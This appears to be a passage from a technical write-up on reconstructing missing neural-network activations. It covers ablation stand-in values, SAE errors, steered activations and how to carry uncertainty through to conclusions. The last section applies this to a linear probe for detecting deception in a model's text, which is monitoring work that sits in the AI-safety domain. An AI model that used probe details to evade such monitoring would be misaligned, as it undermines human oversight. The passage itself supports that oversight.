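Suppose the network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the text continues with the first token, the loss doesn't change, but the divergence is 0.42. A reconstruction can also lower the loss by luck, but it can't make the divergence negative. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, prefer the divergence partly because it requires fewer texts, since it uses the whole predicted distribution while the loss depends only on the token that came next.

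Dhondea and colleagues ran a substitution test on missing activations when they measured accuracy after repairing lost packets. The loss figures for the GLP come from a similar test in which the activations were noisy rather than missing. Filling each missing coordinate with its mean is a more demanding baseline than setting the whole layer to zero.

### Errors that later layers ignore

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes 10x₁ + 0.1x₂. An error of 0.1 in x₁ changes the result by 1, while an error of 5 in x₂ changes it by only 0.5, even though the squared error is 2,500 times as large.

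An error v in reconstructing an activation x has no effect at all if the next layer's weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, because then W(x + v) = Wx. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea from one matrix to everything the network computes after a given layer. The paper points out that an error with no effect on the output can still change activations in the layers in between. Such an error is harmless for predicting the output but not for studying those layers.

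For a small error e, we can approximate the divergence by

½ eᵀFe, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Each entry of the matrix J is the rate at which one output score changes with one coordinate of x, and the network converts these scores into the probabilities p. Replacing F with the identity matrix gives squared error, which treats every direction as equally important.

A good result in the substitution test therefore doesn't prove that the filled-in values are right. In steering, for example, researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that changing such a vector in directions perpendicular to it preserved 95% to 100% of its effect.

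### Inserting the mean or several samples

The conditional mean minimizes expected squared error, but it can be a poor substitute for real activations inside a network because it varies less than they do. In the earlier example, the missing neuron has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with neuron A, so its estimates have a variance of only 0.64. A neuron in the next layer that responds only to values above 2 would respond to 2.3% of the real activations but only 0.6% of the estimates.

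The mean can also lie between two typical values. In the example with two atoms, the missing value is 2 with 90% probability and −2 with 10%, so the mean is 1.6. Suppose the network answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) when the value is x, which gives 98% at 2 and 2% at −2. Inserting the mean gives 96%, while inserting many samples from the posterior and averaging the resulting probabilities gives 89%.

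The two procedures compute different things:

- inserting the mean: f(x_O, E[x_M | x_O])
- averaging over samples: E[f(x_O, x_M) | x_O]

Here f is the rest of the network. Inserting the mean shows what the network does with one vector, which it might never produce on its own. Averaging the outputs over samples estimates what the network did with the real vector. In the example, the real probability was either 98% or 2%, but if the posterior is correct, 89% has the lowest expected divergence from the original output of any forecast we can make from the log.

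The two procedures agree when f is linear over the range of plausible values. Li and Janson make a similar point about replacing a component with a constant. If the rest of the network is linear in that component, the mean is the constant that gives the smallest squared error in the output, but in a strongly nonlinear network the mean can be arbitrarily bad.

A single sample is a more typical vector than the mean, but its expected squared error is twice as large, 0.72 instead of 0.36 for the missing neuron, so it may do worse than the mean in a substitution test even when the posterior is exactly right. We should average the output probabilities over runs with different samples before computing the loss. If the text continues with "yes" in the example above, the averaged probability gives a loss of 0.12, while the separate runs have an average loss of 0.42.

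We also have to sample all the missing coordinates together, given the observed ones. Grant and colleagues show the danger of mixing coordinates from different inputs, using an example in which the activations fill a disk of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disk's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disk. They prove that mixing coordinates eventually produces points outside almost any other shape too.

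There seems to be no published comparison of the mean and samples on missing activations.

### Stand-in values in ablation studies

Researchers have studied the choice of a stand-in value most closely in ablation. Li and Janson compared several methods on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". The last column of the table shows how far the output moved from the original, as a multiple of the figure for optimal ablation. Each value is the median over attention heads and MLP blocks.

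| Method | Stand-in value | Divergence relative to optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 9.0 |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over the task's inputs | 3.0 |
| Resample ablation | The component's value on another input, chosen at random | 5.6 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that minimizes the average divergence from the original output | 1 |

All four methods remove everything the component conveyed about the input, so lost information can't explain the differences. Li and Janson attribute them to false information that the stand-in value adds. Suppose a network distinguishes two inputs using a single component. If it only lost the component's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a divergence of 0.69. If we insert the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the divergence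 is infinite.

The choice of ablation method also affects the search for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections sufficient for a task. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the divergence was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean ablation, and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked whether their conclusions about circuits depended on the ablation method. Across five models and six tasks, circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were much the same for every example of a task, but removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as its own. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples. Both findings held with mean ablation instead of zero ablation. Accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and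 blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons.

Some of the numbers changed. The average score of neuron circuits in one Llama model fell from 0.49 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 means that a circuit matters no more than a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani didn't repeat the experiments with resample or optimal ablation.

These stand-in values do not depend on the remaining activations, whereas imputation uses those activations to estimate the missing ones. Researchers avoid this dependence in ablation studies because a value inferred from the other activations would bring back the information they want to remove. Good results with one of these constants are therefore not evidence that it is a good reconstruction.

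Ablation can also replace a value with one sampled conditional on the values around it. Some researchers do this to a pixel to measure how much an image classifier depends on it. Li and Janson see little use for this inside a network because, they argue, other neurons in the same layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. That would make accurate imputation possible, but they cite no experiment to support it. The noise that Doimo and colleagues found in image networks limits how accurate such predictions can be.

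### The right output for the wrong reason

We could train a reconstruction to minimize the increase in loss, as optimal ablation does, instead of the squared error. It would then be most accurate in the directions that affect the output. But Li and Janson warn that a value chosen this way may activate mechanisms that the network doesn't normally use for the task.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often this happens in four language models. Liu and Chen added artificial pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then replaced activations to change an answer, for example from "he" to "she", and switched the pathways off to see whether each successful change had depended on them.

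Some of the replacements came from a search trained to produce the new answer. When the added pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. A reconstruction trained on the loss increase could also come to rely on such pathways. One fitted by squared error should be less likely to, since its training doesn't reward any particular output.

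Distance to real activations didn't identify the reconstructions that succeeded for the wrong reason, by relying on added pathways. On the pronoun task it scored only 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because these reconstructions were often closer to real activations than the other successful ones.

Liu and Chen propose a test that we could also apply to reconstructions. They limit every neuron in the later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the added pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

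In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without added pathways, at most 0.8% of successful replacements relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so for one search that was not allowed to use the most natural directions.

The substitution test can also miss errors, because later layers sometimes compensate for a wrong activation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, a later one partly made up for the loss by contributing more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this effect for single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3. To detect these errors, we can compare the activations of the next few layers as well as the output.

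### What SAE errors contribute

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave out part of every activation, and researchers who insert them into a model often add the missing part back. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani saved each SAE's error on the original input and added it to the reconstruction, so the model's output stayed the same. On their task prompts, these errors accounted for 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22.

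Experiments from 2025 tested how such errors affect subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B. After a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb must agree with "girls". The experimenters scored the model's preference for the correct verb form on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with all SAE features and errors set to their averages. Setting only the errors to their averages, at the last word and in all but the last two layers, reduced the score to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 raised it to about 0.8, with the errors still at their averages. Most of the errors' effect on this task therefore seems to pass through a few later features. These results are preliminary and cover only one task.

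One objection is that the errors may contain no useful information about the sentence. An SAE reconstruction plus an average error is a vector that the network never produces, and later layers may handle it badly for that reason alone. Restoring the true error makes the vector typical again, which could be the only reason it helps. Restoring the later features doesn't rule this out, since an atypical vector could also have suppressed those features.

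One could separate the two explanations by inserting the error from another sentence with similar active features. This error would have a realistic size and direction but contain no information about the current sentence. If it did much less damage than the average error, atypicality would explain much of the original drop. If it did as much damage, lost information would be the more likely explanation, although an error from another sentence may not fit the other features either.

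### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation a prompt can produce. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, and each produces one vector at each position and layer, so the reachable activations are isolated points in a continuous space.

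For each pair of prompts, the proof uses the squared distance between a steered activation of one and a normal activation of the other, as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it is either zero for all weights or nonzero with probability 1 when the weights are random. Finding one set of weights for which the two activations differ therefore proves that they differ with probability 1 for random weights.

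The proof makes several assumptions:

- The network uses smooth activation functions, such as GELU.
- Its weights start at random values, and training takes a finite number of steps.
- The steering vector is random, or is the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts.
- Two activations match only if they are exactly equal.

Mishra and colleagues also consider a steering vector chosen to produce a reachable activation. Even then, the activations at the next position almost surely differ. In experiments with three small models, they applied SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers prompts from hidden states, to steered activations. It found no match even for the first token. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the model's normal behavior rather than the steered behavior.

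The proof doesn't carry over directly to reconstructions, because one would have to find suitable weights again for each method and because operations such as TopK aren't smooth. A method that copies a whole stored activation is a clear exception, since a real prompt produced that activation.

Even without the proof, a reconstruction sampled from a continuous posterior almost surely matches no reachable activation, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite set of points. This is no reason to reject the reconstruction, since adding 0.000001 to one coordinate of a real activation would almost surely make it unreachable too, with no noticeable effect on the output. The size and direction of a reconstruction's error matter more than whether some prompt could produce exactly the same vector. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations can come to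 reachable ones, and their theorem doesn't cover rounded numbers.

### Passing the uncertainty on to a conclusion

The purpose of a reconstruction is often to answer a question, such as whether a probe would have detected deception in the text. A linear probe computes w·x, where w is its vector of weights. If the posterior of x has mean x̂ and covariance C, the reading has

mean = w·x̂

variance = wᵀCw

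Coordinates observed without noise have zeros in C, so only the missing ones contribute. Suppose two coordinates are missing, each with a posterior variance of 1 and a probe weight of 1. The variance of the reading depends on the correlation between their errors. If the posterior is Gaussian, the estimated reading is 1, and the probe warns when the reading is above 0, the probability of a warning is as follows.

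| Correlation between the errors | Variance of the reading | Probability of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 70% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 76% |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | 94% |

A separate error bar for each coordinate is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to calculate these probabilities.

The formulas for the mean and variance hold for any posterior, but the probability of a warning depends on the posterior's shape. For a mixture, we can compute the probability under each component and average the results using the component weights. The shape matters most when the posterior has two candidates on opposite sides of the threshold.

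Some probes convert their reading r into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−r)). If the estimated reading is 3, the probability is 95%. But if the reading has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability over its distribution is only about 80%. Using the point estimate alone would give a probability too close to 0 or 1.

The same approach works for the network's output. If we insert the posterior mean and the errors are small, the expected divergence from the original output is about ½ trace(FC), where F is the matrix from the approximation above. If we have the weights, we can therefore estimate how much a reconstruction changes the output without seeing the true activation. For larger errors, we can insert 100 posterior samples and count how often the conclusion holds. If it holds in 90 of them, its estimated probability is 90%, with a sampling error of about three percentage points.

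For conclusions drawn from many texts, statisticians use multiple imputation. They fill in the whole dataset m times with different posterior samples, repeat the analysis on each copy, and compute

total variance = U + (1 + 1/m)B

where U is the average variance reported by the separate analyses, and B is the variance between their results. For example, suppose we estimate a probe's average reading from five completed copies of a log, with U = 0.0004 and B = 0.0005. The total variance is 0.001, so the standard error is 0.032 instead of the 0.02 we would report if we treated the filled-in values as real.

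All of these calculations rely on C or the samples, including the correlations between errors they represent, being right. When only one probe matters, we can avoid estimating C by hiding the same coordinates in complete activations, predicting w·x from the rest, and applying split conformal prediction to the prediction errors. The interval is for the reading the probe would have given on the complete activation, so it doesn't account for the probe's own mistakes.
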